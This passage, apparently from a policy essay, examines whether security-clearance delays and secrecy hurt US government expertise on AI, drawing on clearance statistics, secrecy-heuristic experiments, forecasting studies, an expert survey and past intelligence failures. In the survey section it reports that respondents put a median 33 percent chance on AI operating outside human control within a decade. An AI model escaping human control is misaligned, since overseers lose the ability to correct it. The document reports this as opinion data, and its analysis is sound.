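| Czyz | Government-wide, Top Secret | Whole process | Fastest 90% | Jan–Mar 2025 | 206 |
| Performance Accountability Council | Government-wide, high risk | Whole process | Fastest 90% | Jul–Sep 2025 | 220 |
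| Performance Accountability Council | Government-wide, high risk | Whole process | Fastest 90% | Jan–Mar 2026 | 148 |
| Performance Accountability Council | Government-wide, high risk | Investigation | Fastest 90% | Apr–Jun 2026 | 67 |
| Performance Accountability Council | Government-wide, high risk | Investigation | All | Apr–Jun 2026 | 82 |
| ClearanceJobs | Contractors, Top Secret | Whole process | All | 2026 | 243 |

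Reported clearance times depend mostly on which stage they cover. An official's figure of 67 days for Top Secret investigations may be correct, but it leaves out adjudication, which must also be finished before the applicant can read anything secret.

The average also depends on which cases are counted. Since 2004, agencies have usually reported the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases, a method that Congress established. If nine applicants wait 100 days each and a tenth waits 600, the fastest 90 percent average 100 days, but all ten average 150. The council switched to counting all cases in the spring of 2026. This gives a fuller picture, but it makes new figures look worse beside old ones. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave an average of 227 days under the old method for contractors' Top Secret cases in October to December 2025. The rise from 227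 to 243 days may therefore come partly or wholly from the new method.

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases could matter a lot for AI. Cases involving relatives abroad, debts or drugs take longer, so many of the experts whom reformers worry about are probably in that tenth. William Henderson, a former clearance investigator, argues on ClearanceJobs that the government should publish the distribution of waiting times, because applicants can learn little about their chances of a long delay even from an average for all cases. He also notes that government-wide averages include large numbers of military recruits, so they differ greatly from averages for contractors.

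Even figures that should match sometimes differ. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk investigations, while the main report for the same quarter gives 67. For January to March 2026, the Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported 57 days for Top Secret investigations, but that was the speed at the end of the quarter. The next report gave the quarter's average for high-risk investigations as 90 days.

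The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared published statistics from data that seven agencies had to report to the Director of National Intelligence for one quarter of 2024 with the agencies' records of individual cases. Of the 305 statistics, 191 (63 percent) were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured speed, 36 were inaccurate. The auditors did not choose the agencies as a representative sample, but the seven included the Pentagon, which alone reports on about 93 percent of the people with clearances or sensitive jobs.

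Most of the errors in the speed figures came from one mistake. DCSA was supposed to remove the slowest tenth of cases by total time and then average each stage for the remaining cases, but it removed the slowest tenth separately at each stage.

A hypothetical set of ten cases shows why this hides delays. Eight take 80 days to investigate and 40 to adjudicate, one takes 300 and 40, and one takes 80 and 250. The official rule would drop the case with the slow investigation, since its total of 340 days is the longest, and the other nine would average about 63 days in adjudication. DCSA's method would also drop the 250-day adjudication when averaging that stage, which would lower the average to 40 days.

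DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 until it corrected it for fiscal year 2025. The mistake affected the measured processing times for 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government, so many of the figures that Congress and the public saw for those years were too low. In one case, the Pentagon appeared to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed. GAO also found that timing starts only when the applicant submits the form, so the official figures leave out any earlier delays.

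The corrected figures still miss the government's own goals. The average for early 2025 was 206 days, against a goal of 114 days, as Czyz told Congress. Agencies had also missed their goals for the investigation stage of first-time Secret and Top Secret clearances since 2021. The improvement since the summer of 2025 is large enough that it is probably real, but it started from a poor position.

### What eight months means in AI

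An eight-month wait matters more in a field that changes quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

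If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 2.2 times during a 243-day clearance case, growing to about 4.6 times its starting length. If models can handle ten-hour tasks when an expert applies, their successors will be able to handle 46-hour tasks by the time she is cleared. A case at an intelligence agency that lasts nine to twelve months covers 2.5 to 3.3 doublings, or growth of about six to ten times. Even if the government met its 75-day target, task length would grow by about 60 percent while she waited.

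The expert can keep up with new models if she stays in her job at an AI company until her clearance arrives, but the agency has to judge models without her help during those months. Suppose it wanted her to write harder hacking tests because the existing ones had become too easy. By the time she could see the classified tests, the replacements that the agency planned when it made the offer might also be too easy.

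The delay could also affect whom agencies choose. A manager who knows that an outside expert cannot start for eight months may give the work to someone already cleared, even if that person knows much less about AI. That would be sensible for a project due in three months, but if managers do it every time, the agency will never hire the expert.

The calculation is for the worst case, in which an agency starts vetting an expert only once it needs her. Starting the paperwork early would avoid much of the delay.

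### Drugs, shares and slow hiring

LawAI's interviews suggest that officials apply the drug rules unevenly. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago, so an applicant rejected by one agency might have passed at another. Agencies can sometimes approve a person with a drug history because they need a particular skill, but they decide case by case, without consistent standards, which probably adds to the delay. The study does not include a count of the AI experts who are rejected over drug use or decide not to apply.

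Clearance rules also slow people who already hold clearances. When a cleared employee changes agencies, the new agency may take weeks or months to accept the old clearance, even if it is at or above the level the new job requires. A contractor's employee who has not used classified information for more than two years needs a new clearance.

Owning shares in an AI company can be as much of an obstacle as having relatives abroad, because an expert might have to sell them. Agencies can lessen the problem by appointing experts as special government employees, who serve up to 130 days a year under looser conflict-of-interest rules. Most conflict-of-interest rules for federal staff do not apply to contractors' employees.

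The rules keep out different experts for different reasons. Doctoral students and young academics rarely own shares in AI companies and have time for short government jobs, but many of them are not citizens. Some citizens at the leading companies could be cleared, but they often hold large amounts of stock. The easiest people to bring in are at research centers such as RAND and MITRE, which work closely with the government and employ many people who already have clearances. LawAI thinks these centers can't supply enough AI talent on their own.

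Government hiring filters out some candidates before vetting begins. Hiring staff may not know enough about AI to judge candidates, and they tend to rely on advanced degrees, which some good AI researchers don't have. Some researchers at frontier companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security because of its bureaucracy and their objections to its work, which changes to clearance rules would not address.

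### Would better pay matter more?

Pay is the strongest rival explanation. LawAI reports that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven- or eight-figure packages, while federal pay is capped at six figures. One of the faster routes for hiring outside experts had a maximum base salary of about $163,000 a year in 2025. A researcher earning $2 million a year would take a pay cut of more than 90 percent to accept that job.

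But agencies can sometimes get around the pay gap. An outside expert appointed under that route can waive the government salary and keep being paid by her employer, though this makes her conflicts of interest worse. Pay may therefore matter less than citizenship and stock for short assignments, but it probably matters more for permanent jobs, at least among citizens with no serious problems in their background.

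Vetting delays even people who are willing to accept a government salary. In September 2026, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance as it tried to rebuild after losing staff the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Vetting was therefore holding up at least some useful recruits, but it is unclear how many of the 250 know much about AI, and some delay may be justified to protect secrets. It would be more useful to know how many of them take other jobs before their clearances come through.

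Defenders of the present rules can also point to an estimate in the council's supplement that about 80 percent of the people being vetted do not have to wait for a final decision before starting work. Agencies can approve them after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and a few important records while the full investigation continues. In 2025, thirteen agencies approved more than 144,000 people this way, saving an average of 132 days per case.

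These numbers are a poor guide to classified AI work. Only about half of agencies responded to the latest request for data, and many of the jobs involve no secrets. Part of a recent jump came from low-level checks for the Department of Agriculture. A new employee with permission to start work can do unclassified tasks in the meantime, which may be useful for testing a model that anyone can download, but she can't see classified material such as a secret benchmark or an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory.

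Interim clearances come closer to solving the problem, because they can give people some access to classified information before the final decision. Experts told LawAI that interim clearances can save several months. But some agencies rarely use them, and others restrict the holders' work so much that the clearance is of little use. Applicants with complications in their background are also the least likely to get one quickly. Henderson wants the government to publish how many contractors receive interim clearances and how long they wait. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the 243-day average overstates how long people wait to do useful classified work.

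Many advisers need no clearance. Clearances matter for a narrower set of jobs, such as building the classified hacking benchmark or interpreting stolen code. This weakens the reformers' case if most of what the government needs to know about AI is public. But very small teams do the secret work, which strengthens the case for clearing a few carefully chosen people. CAISI, for example, had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI did its study, so three delayed specialists would equal more than a tenth of its staff.

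To help separate the effect of clearances from that of pay, an agency could record how many AI specialists turn down an offer after hearing the salary, how many withdraw during vetting and how many it refuses. Losses at the first stage would suggest that pay is the problem, although some of those candidates may also have thought about the investigation ahead. The agency could ask them in exit interviews. The records would need to cover AI specialists separately, because a few hundred researchers would barely affect figures for millions of soldiers and contractors.

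A cleaner comparison would be between two jobs with the same salary and similar AI work, only one of which requires a clearance. If the unclassified job attracted many more qualified applicants, vetting would be a likely cause. Contractors offer a second comparison, since they can pay more than the government but must follow the same clearance rules. If they also struggled to fill cleared AI jobs at salaries close to those of the leading companies, pay could not be the main explanation.

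The recent drop in waiting times lets agencies check whether delay was keeping AI specialists out of government. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the average wait for high-risk jobs fell by about a third, from 220 to 148 days, while federal salaries changed far less. If more AI specialists accepted government offers after the wait shortened, and fewer withdrew, delay had been keeping some of them away. Staff cuts and hiring freezes in the same period would complicate the result, but agencies could compare AI specialists with other recruits affected by the same cuts.

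None of these comparisons can measure the effect of the citizenship rule, because agencies don't make offers to people they can't clear. That effect depends on how many of the people who build and test frontier models are US citizens. Their employers already have this information, because every new hire in the United States must state on a federal form whether they are a citizen. The companies could publish a total without naming anyone.

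## Whether secret information improves judgment

Psychologists have shown in experiments that people tend to trust information more when they think it is secret. This fits Ellsberg's warning that officials with high clearances stop learning from everyone else. It is less clear that this tendency makes trained analysts worse at their jobs. A secret marking can be a reasonable sign of quality, and the best-known contests between cleared analysts and other forecasters were better tests of forecasting methods than of access to secrets.

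### The same document, marked secret or public

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge foreign policy information. The secrecy heuristic is a rule of thumb by which people infer that information is good because it is secret.

The participants in the first experiment were people recruited online, not officials. They made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information.

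In the second experiment, people judged documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and thought they were better when the researchers presented them as secret. According to *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article by the researchers, one experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had already released both, so the researchers could present the same text as secret or not.

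In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, a post on an intelligence analysis blog, Richey (2013) reports that people rated the secret information 7.46 on average and the public information 6.93, on a scale from 1 to 11. This modest difference would rarely make a poor secret report look better than a strong public one, but it could decide between two reports of similar quality.

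In the third experiment, people again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was secret. They also rated other people's decisions more highly when those decisions were based on secret information. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision. Together, these figures imply a sample of about 50 people, so at least one experiment was probably small.

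The result on other people's decisions matters most for oversight. If the NSA judges an AI model dangerous on the basis of secret tests, a senator may find that judgment wiser than if the tests were public, even though secrecy makes it harder for her to check. Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes a similar suggestion the researchers made about the 2013 dispute over NSA surveillance, that the public may assume the information a secret program gathers is valuable without examining what it is.

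### Whether the extra trust is a mistake

Dick Heuer, a CIA veteran known for his work on analysts' mental errors, objected in a comment on Richey's post that nobody could call a preference for classified information a bias without showing that the unclassified information was more likely to be correct.

Heuer was right that the experiments lack a correct answer. The participants could not find out how accurate the papers were, so nobody can say whether they trusted the secret version too much or the public version too little. But his standard for finding an error was too strict. If secret reports on some subject are right 80 percent of the time and public ones 60 percent, an analyst who treats every secret report as 95 percent certain is making an error, even though the secret reports are more accurate.

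How much extra trust a marking deserves also depends on how carefully officials apply it. Another commenter on the post noted that secrecy stops being a good indicator of reliability when officials overuse it. In the same hypothetical case, if needlessly classified reports are only as accurate as public ones and make up a tenth of secret reports, secret reports will be right 78 percent of the time. If they make up half, the figure falls to 70 percent, and the advantage over public reports shrinks from 18 points to 10. An analyst who learned to trust the marking when officials used it sparingly would now trust it too much, so overclassification could damage judgment even if people responded to secrecy the same way as before.

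These experiments don't quite test Ellsberg's warning, which concerned officials who read secret reports for years. The participants reacted once to a label. With routine, people might become less excited by secrets, or they might grow more likely to ignore outsiders, and a single session can't show which.

### How analysts weigh their sources

A paper from the National Intelligence University (2021), which teaches US intelligence staff, describes a strong preference across the agencies for classified over open sources, "at times to the detriment of accuracy and information sharing." This is an informed judgment about the agencies' culture, and notable coming from an intelligence school, but it doesn't measure how often the preference leads analysts to wrong conclusions.

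Analysts also often receive raw intelligence with two ratings that members of the public reading a secret document do not have. Under a system that NATO uses, a letter from A to E rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 5 rates the credibility of the information. F marks a source that nobody can judge yet, and 6 marks information that nobody can judge. A report marked A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true. An analyst who has these ratings has less reason to guess at a report's quality from the word "secret."

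But training evidently doesn't guarantee that people use these ratings consistently. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked small groups of intelligence analysts how likely information was to be accurate, repeating some items. Analysts' answers were more consistent when the two ratings agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1.

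The rating system also works poorly for some AI evidence. If an unknown graduate student posted a method that cut the cost of training a model by 90 percent, an analyst strictly applying an older version of the NATO standard would rate the source F, because it has no track record. The claim itself would get a 5 if it contradicted earlier reports, or a 6 if there was nothing to compare it with. Yet any well-equipped laboratory could rerun the experiment within weeks, and a successful rerun would improve the rating. The analyst's willingness to take the student seriously may then depend less on attitudes to secrecy than on whether the agency has anyone free to do the rerun.

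### How to score a forecast

Forecasting contests can measure accuracy, which the secrecy experiments could not. Researchers usually score them with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For N questions, with forecasts p and outcomes o, the formula is:

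Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)²

Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a foreign laboratory will release a new model before July. Her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the laboratory does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A colleague who said 60 percent would score 0.16 or 0.36, and someone who answered 50 percent every time would always score 0.25. Lower scores are better, so confidence improves a forecaster's score when she is right and worsens it heavily when she is wrong. Over many questions, people do best by stating what they believe.

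Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so raw scores from two studies can be compared only if both used the same formula.

### Outsiders against cleared analysts

A popular claim is that ordinary people using public information beat cleared intelligence analysts by about 30 percent. It comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university-led team whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament paid for by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. The project's forecasts were compared with those from a prediction market that the agencies ran for their own analysts on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the group's forecast.

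A 30 percent better Brier score is a smaller gap than it sounds. A forecaster who gave 55 percent to every event that happened would score about 0.20, while one who gave 63 percent would score about 0.14, which is roughly 30 percent better.

The two groups also differed in how they made and combined their forecasts, not only in their access to secrets. The project pooled its volunteers' forecasts statistically, while the agencies relied on a market price. If pooling works better than a market, or if the market had too few active traders, the volunteers could have forecast more accurately even if secrets were useful. The choice of questions probably helped the volunteers too. A public tournament can ask only questions that outsiders can understand and that public events will settle, which excludes many of the questions where an intercepted message would help most.

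Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified market with the agencies' ordinary written reports. They drew 99 questions from finished reports and had analysts trade on them in the market. Since written reports rarely contain exact probabilities, five analysts who had not worked on them acted as readers. Each reader gave a personal forecast, read the report, estimated the probability it implied, updated that estimate using newer information, and then gave a new personal forecast. They concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports.

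Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed their data and disagreed. His average Brier scores were:

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimates, updated with newer information | 0.238 |
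| Readers' own final forecasts | 0.150 |

Before they had opened a report, individual readers did about as well as the market, which undercuts the idea that the market won through the wisdom of crowds. They did worse when they had to work out what a report implied, scoring 0.252, about what someone would get by answering 50 percent every time.

Mandel doubted that this reflected the quality of the reports. The readers' estimates of what the reports implied followed their own earlier opinions, with a correlation of 0.52. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts and of their estimates correlated at 0.98, so how accurate the reports appeared depended largely on who read them. Stastny and Lehner had tested for this influence by checking whether a reader's own view and estimate fell on the same side of the group average. They did in 61 percent of cases, and Stastny and Lehner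 judged the effect small. Mandel's measure uses more of the data, and his criticism is convincing, although five readers are too few for a firm conclusion.

The drop from 0.194 to 0.150 in the readers' own scores is the closest the study comes to evidence that intelligence reports help. But by the end, readers had also considered newer information, which would have improved their forecasts anyway. Everyone in the study also worked inside the agencies. The market was open only to government intelligence analysts, and the reports' authors and the five readers came from the same profession. The study therefore compares forecasting methods among insiders and can't show what a clearance adds.

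Mandel listed other differences that could favor the market. Its traders chose their questions, decided when to forecast and got clear feedback on their accuracy, while analysts writing reports usually had assigned topics and deadlines. The traders had also volunteered, so they were probably better at forecasting than the average analyst.

### What national security professionals think AI can do

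Forecasting contests have mostly covered world events, but *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people in the field about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Respondents answered more than 70 questions and could receive $150.

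About 87 percent of the respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence community. The researchers found respondents through professional networks and personal recommendations, so the sample doesn't represent the whole profession. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are probably far better informed about AI than most national security staff.

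The respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 92 percent thought current AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent thought they could match human experts on specific tasks. In a separate group of 25, mostly specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, 70 percent thought AI was already making biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop or would do so within two to three years.

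Respondents agreed much less about control. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and 39 percent were skeptical.

Respondents were more critical of their colleagues. Asked in an open question where the national security community most misunderstands AI, they most often pointed to the speed of progress, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others blamed a shortage of technical staff, dependence on companies' claims, and the government's inability to test systems itself. Secrecy was not among the main themes, though one respondent, in an answer about the military's use of AI, mentioned classification as an obstacle to combining data.

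Those answers support the view that staffing and testing matter more than secrecy. They are weaker evidence against Ellsberg, because people who had picked up the habit he described might not notice it. Some respondents also thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others.

The survey can't show whether clearances change what people believe about AI, because the published results don't separate respondents with clearances from those without. The agency figures can't fill this gap, because roughly 20 respondents had served in the intelligence community, and many former defense officials and diplomats will have held clearances too. A percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points, even in a random sample.

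Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' AI timelines are close to those of professional forecasters who work in public. If years of reading secrets badly distorted people's sense of how fast AI is moving, the two groups' timelines might have differed. But the respondents follow the same public debate as the forecasters, and people who had stopped following it might have answered very differently.

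### From world events to AI models

The results of the secrecy experiments probably apply to AI in one narrow case, when an analyst has a secret report and a public paper that disagree about the same thing. Nothing about AI obviously makes people less impressed by a secret marking. If anything, officials with little technical training may rely on the marking more, because they have fewer other clues to a report's quality.

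The forecasting results carry over less well to assessing AI models. Questions about coups and treaties mostly concern future events that depend on people who hide their plans. The current capabilities of a downloadable AI model are closer to what Gregory Sims calls a mystery, so a cleared analyst and an outsider with similar equipment and skill should reach similar answers.

The typical errors may differ too. Mandel found that the readers' forecasts tended to overestimate the probability of events, as people do when they forget how rarely such events happen. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought their colleagues made the opposite mistake about AI. If years of scored forecasts had taught an analyst to expect things to stay as they are, that habit would improve their forecasts about coups but worsen those about AI models.

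Feedback on AI assessments is also harder to get. Forecasters improve partly by learning when they were wrong. Someone who predicts whether a government will fall by December will know by then, but someone who judges whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent may never find out, since nobody should run the full experiment. Agencies can score forecasts of test results, but doing well on those does not guarantee good judgment about real use.

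For models the government can run, an agency could test directly whether secret information improves judgment. It could ask 60 cleared analysts questions such as whether a newly released Chinese model will solve at least half the tasks in a certain hacking test. Half the analysts, chosen at random, would get the classified reports on the developer as well as the public material, and the others would get only the public material. A week later the agency would run the tests and compute the Brier scores for each group's forecasts. Mandel urged the agencies to run similar trials of their forecasting methods, with the same questions for every group.

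If the analysts with classified reports scored better than those without, the secret information would have helped. If they were more confident but no more accurate, critics of secrecy would have much stronger evidence. A third group, of AI specialists without clearances, could answer from the public material, and their scores would show how much expertise matters. The trial would not settle how useful secrets are for judging systems that a foreign laboratory keeps private. A single intercepted message about such a system might be more useful than all the public papers on the subject, but forecasts about it could be scored only after a release or a leak.

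## What secrecy contributed to past intelligence failures

Outsiders can seldom tell what a secret assessment left out. After several famous intelligence failures, however, official investigators read the files, questioned the analysts and published accounts of who had known what. These accounts let us check each case for a blind spot, meaning a knowable fact that secrecy kept out of the assessment and that would have changed the result.

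Of four well-documented failures, only the September 11 attacks come close to meeting all three conditions. Secrecy played a small or uncertain part in the surprise over the first Soviet atomic bomb and in the mistaken claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes, and almost no part in the slow start on COVID-19. In a fifth case, secret intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

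The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the agency's own journal, traces this forecast back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953, so their forecast had become more precise but less accurate as they studied the question.

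The analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the Second World War began. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

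The analysts therefore based their estimates on the supply of uranium, which a bomb program requires. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Washington and London had also taken control of foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment. The CIA took its figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

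It did have a strong clue. In December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet-occupied part of Germany, revealed that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, about 70 to 120 times the entire U.S. production rate. Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nothing outside the nuclear industry needed so much of it. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

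CIA analysts noted in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set the idea aside because their estimate of Soviet uranium could not support a project of that size. Later that year, the same source supplied shipping papers showing three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow, and CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable for making uranium. Yet the analysts moved their forecast for the first Soviet bomb later, to 1953. The bomb came four months before even the worst case they had described in June, which was January 1950.

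The CIA's analysts did the opposite of the people in the secrecy experiments and trusted ordinary geological data over a well-placed secret source. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data were uneasy with softer information from agents, while Henry Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the problem at the agency, blamed hubris. The office also gave the Soviet bomb little attention, and devoted none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 to the subject.

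US analysts' most likely blind spot was Soviet espionage. Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that they were still unaware of how deeply the Soviets had penetrated the Manhattan Project. According to the National Security Archive, what the spies obtained saved the Soviets a year or two. But even if someone in Washington had known this and told the CIA, taking two years off its most probable date for the first Soviet bomb would have moved it only to mid-1951. The analysts had also considered espionage and decided that the shortage of good ore canceled out any benefit from it.

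The analysts had measured Soviet progress against the American project, which began without anyone knowing whether a bomb would work. The Soviets knew it would, and they could read an official history of the American effort that had been on sale since 1945. Stolen information gave the Soviets only part of their head start, and the analysts could have accounted for the rest without access to any secrets.

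Some inside information even encouraged the analysts' mistake. The July 1948 text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* includes a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. A leader's impatience is poor evidence of his scientists' progress, but the report would have fitted what the analysts already believed.

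### The September 11 attacks, 2001

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed chances to disrupt the plot. In about half, the main problem was that officials did not share what they knew. In the rest, they had the information but failed to plan, see its importance or connect it with other reports.

The clearest example concerns two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on the watchlist that alerts border officials. By March it had a cable showing that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. In January 2001 a source shown photographs from Kuala Lumpur recognized a man who had helped direct the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, three months earlier. The FBI agents investigating the bombing did not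 learn of the identification until after the attacks.

The FBI agents investigating the USS Cole bombing came close to learning who Mihdhar was on June 11, 2001, when an FBI analyst showed them some of the photographs at a meeting in New York. She had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but didn't tell the agents because the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's US visa and Hazmi's flight to the United States, but nobody asked him what he knew and he didn't bring it up. He later told investigators that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

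In August another FBI analyst, who was working at the CIA and reviewing the old cables in her free time, found the evidence and saw at once what it meant. The two men went on the watchlist on August 24. FBI headquarters then asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar but labeled the request "routine," which gave the office 30 days. When one of the *Cole* agents tried to join the search, headquarters told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations kept him out. The search went instead to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The 9/11 Commission concluded that headquarters had misread the rules. The existing *Cole* case already covered Mihdhar, and the NSA had approved passing its information to the *Cole* agent.

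The case clearly meets the first two conditions. Officials knew the facts, and a mixture of formal warnings, misunderstood rules and habit kept those facts from the investigators. It is harder to know whether sharing them would have stopped the attacks. The Commission thought a bigger and different search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but it would have needed luck as well as skill. Detaining them could have derailed the plot. The Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have been enough, because neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country.

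Missing facts create a blind spot, however, if they would have changed the assessment, and these very probably would have. Agents who knew the *Cole* bombers well would have learned that an associate of the bombers had a US visa and that his companion had already flown to California. They would have had good reason to start looking for both men in June, or even the year before.

Granting more clearances would not have helped at the New York meeting, because the people with the missing facts were already in the room. The 9/11 Commission blamed the "need to know" principle, which assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need information. The Commission also noted that agencies punished people for disclosing too much but never for sharing too little, the same imbalance that leads officials to overclassify documents.

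Other missed chances had less to do with secrecy. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis arranged the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with extremist views, and suspected that he might be planning to hijack a plane. Aides briefed the CIA director on the case on August 23 under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." The FBI's acting director, whose subordinates could have told him at any time, did not hear of the arrest until September 11. FBI headquarters doubted that the evidence justified a search of Moussaoui's computer. The British report that he had attended an al Qaeda camp arrived only on September 13.

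### Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2002

In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum alloy tubes. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at very high speed to produce material for weapons. The Energy Department, home to the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, most of them called the tubes compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no sign of such a program and concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

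The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report of an inquiry President George W. Bush ordered, is the fullest account of how the Energy Department lost the argument over the tubes Iraq was seeking. The department had good evidence that the tubes were for rockets. They had exactly the same dimensions, and were made of the same alloy, as the rocket tubes Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, and they would have made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to produce one weapon a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department pointed out that no country trying to get the bomb had ever run that many.

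The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognized authority on conventional weapons, judged the Energy Department's explanation that the tubes were for rockets highly unlikely. This made the CIA more confident in its own view. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, which the Energy Department had described in detail in an August 2001 assessment. The analysts told the inquiry that they had never received that assessment and had no access to the inspectors' information.

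This is the closest the tubes dispute comes to a blind spot. One part of the government had the decisive fact, and the Army center, which needed it, could hardly have kept its position had it known. But there is no evidence that secrecy stood in the way. The WMD Commission thought the Army analysts could and should have looked harder, and it did not identify any rule that would have stopped them from getting the figures.

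In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took the price Iraq was paying, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much it wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube made to looser standards. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story. They treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so it could not count against the centrifuge theory.

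The analysts were suspicious because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had believed in 1990. Their fear of being fooled again contributed to their overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

The Energy Department also weakened its own case by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It reached that conclusion partly because of reports, later traced to forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Its analyst admitted to the inquiry that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. A reader of the estimate would have seen the best-informed experts reject one piece of evidence but accept the conclusion.

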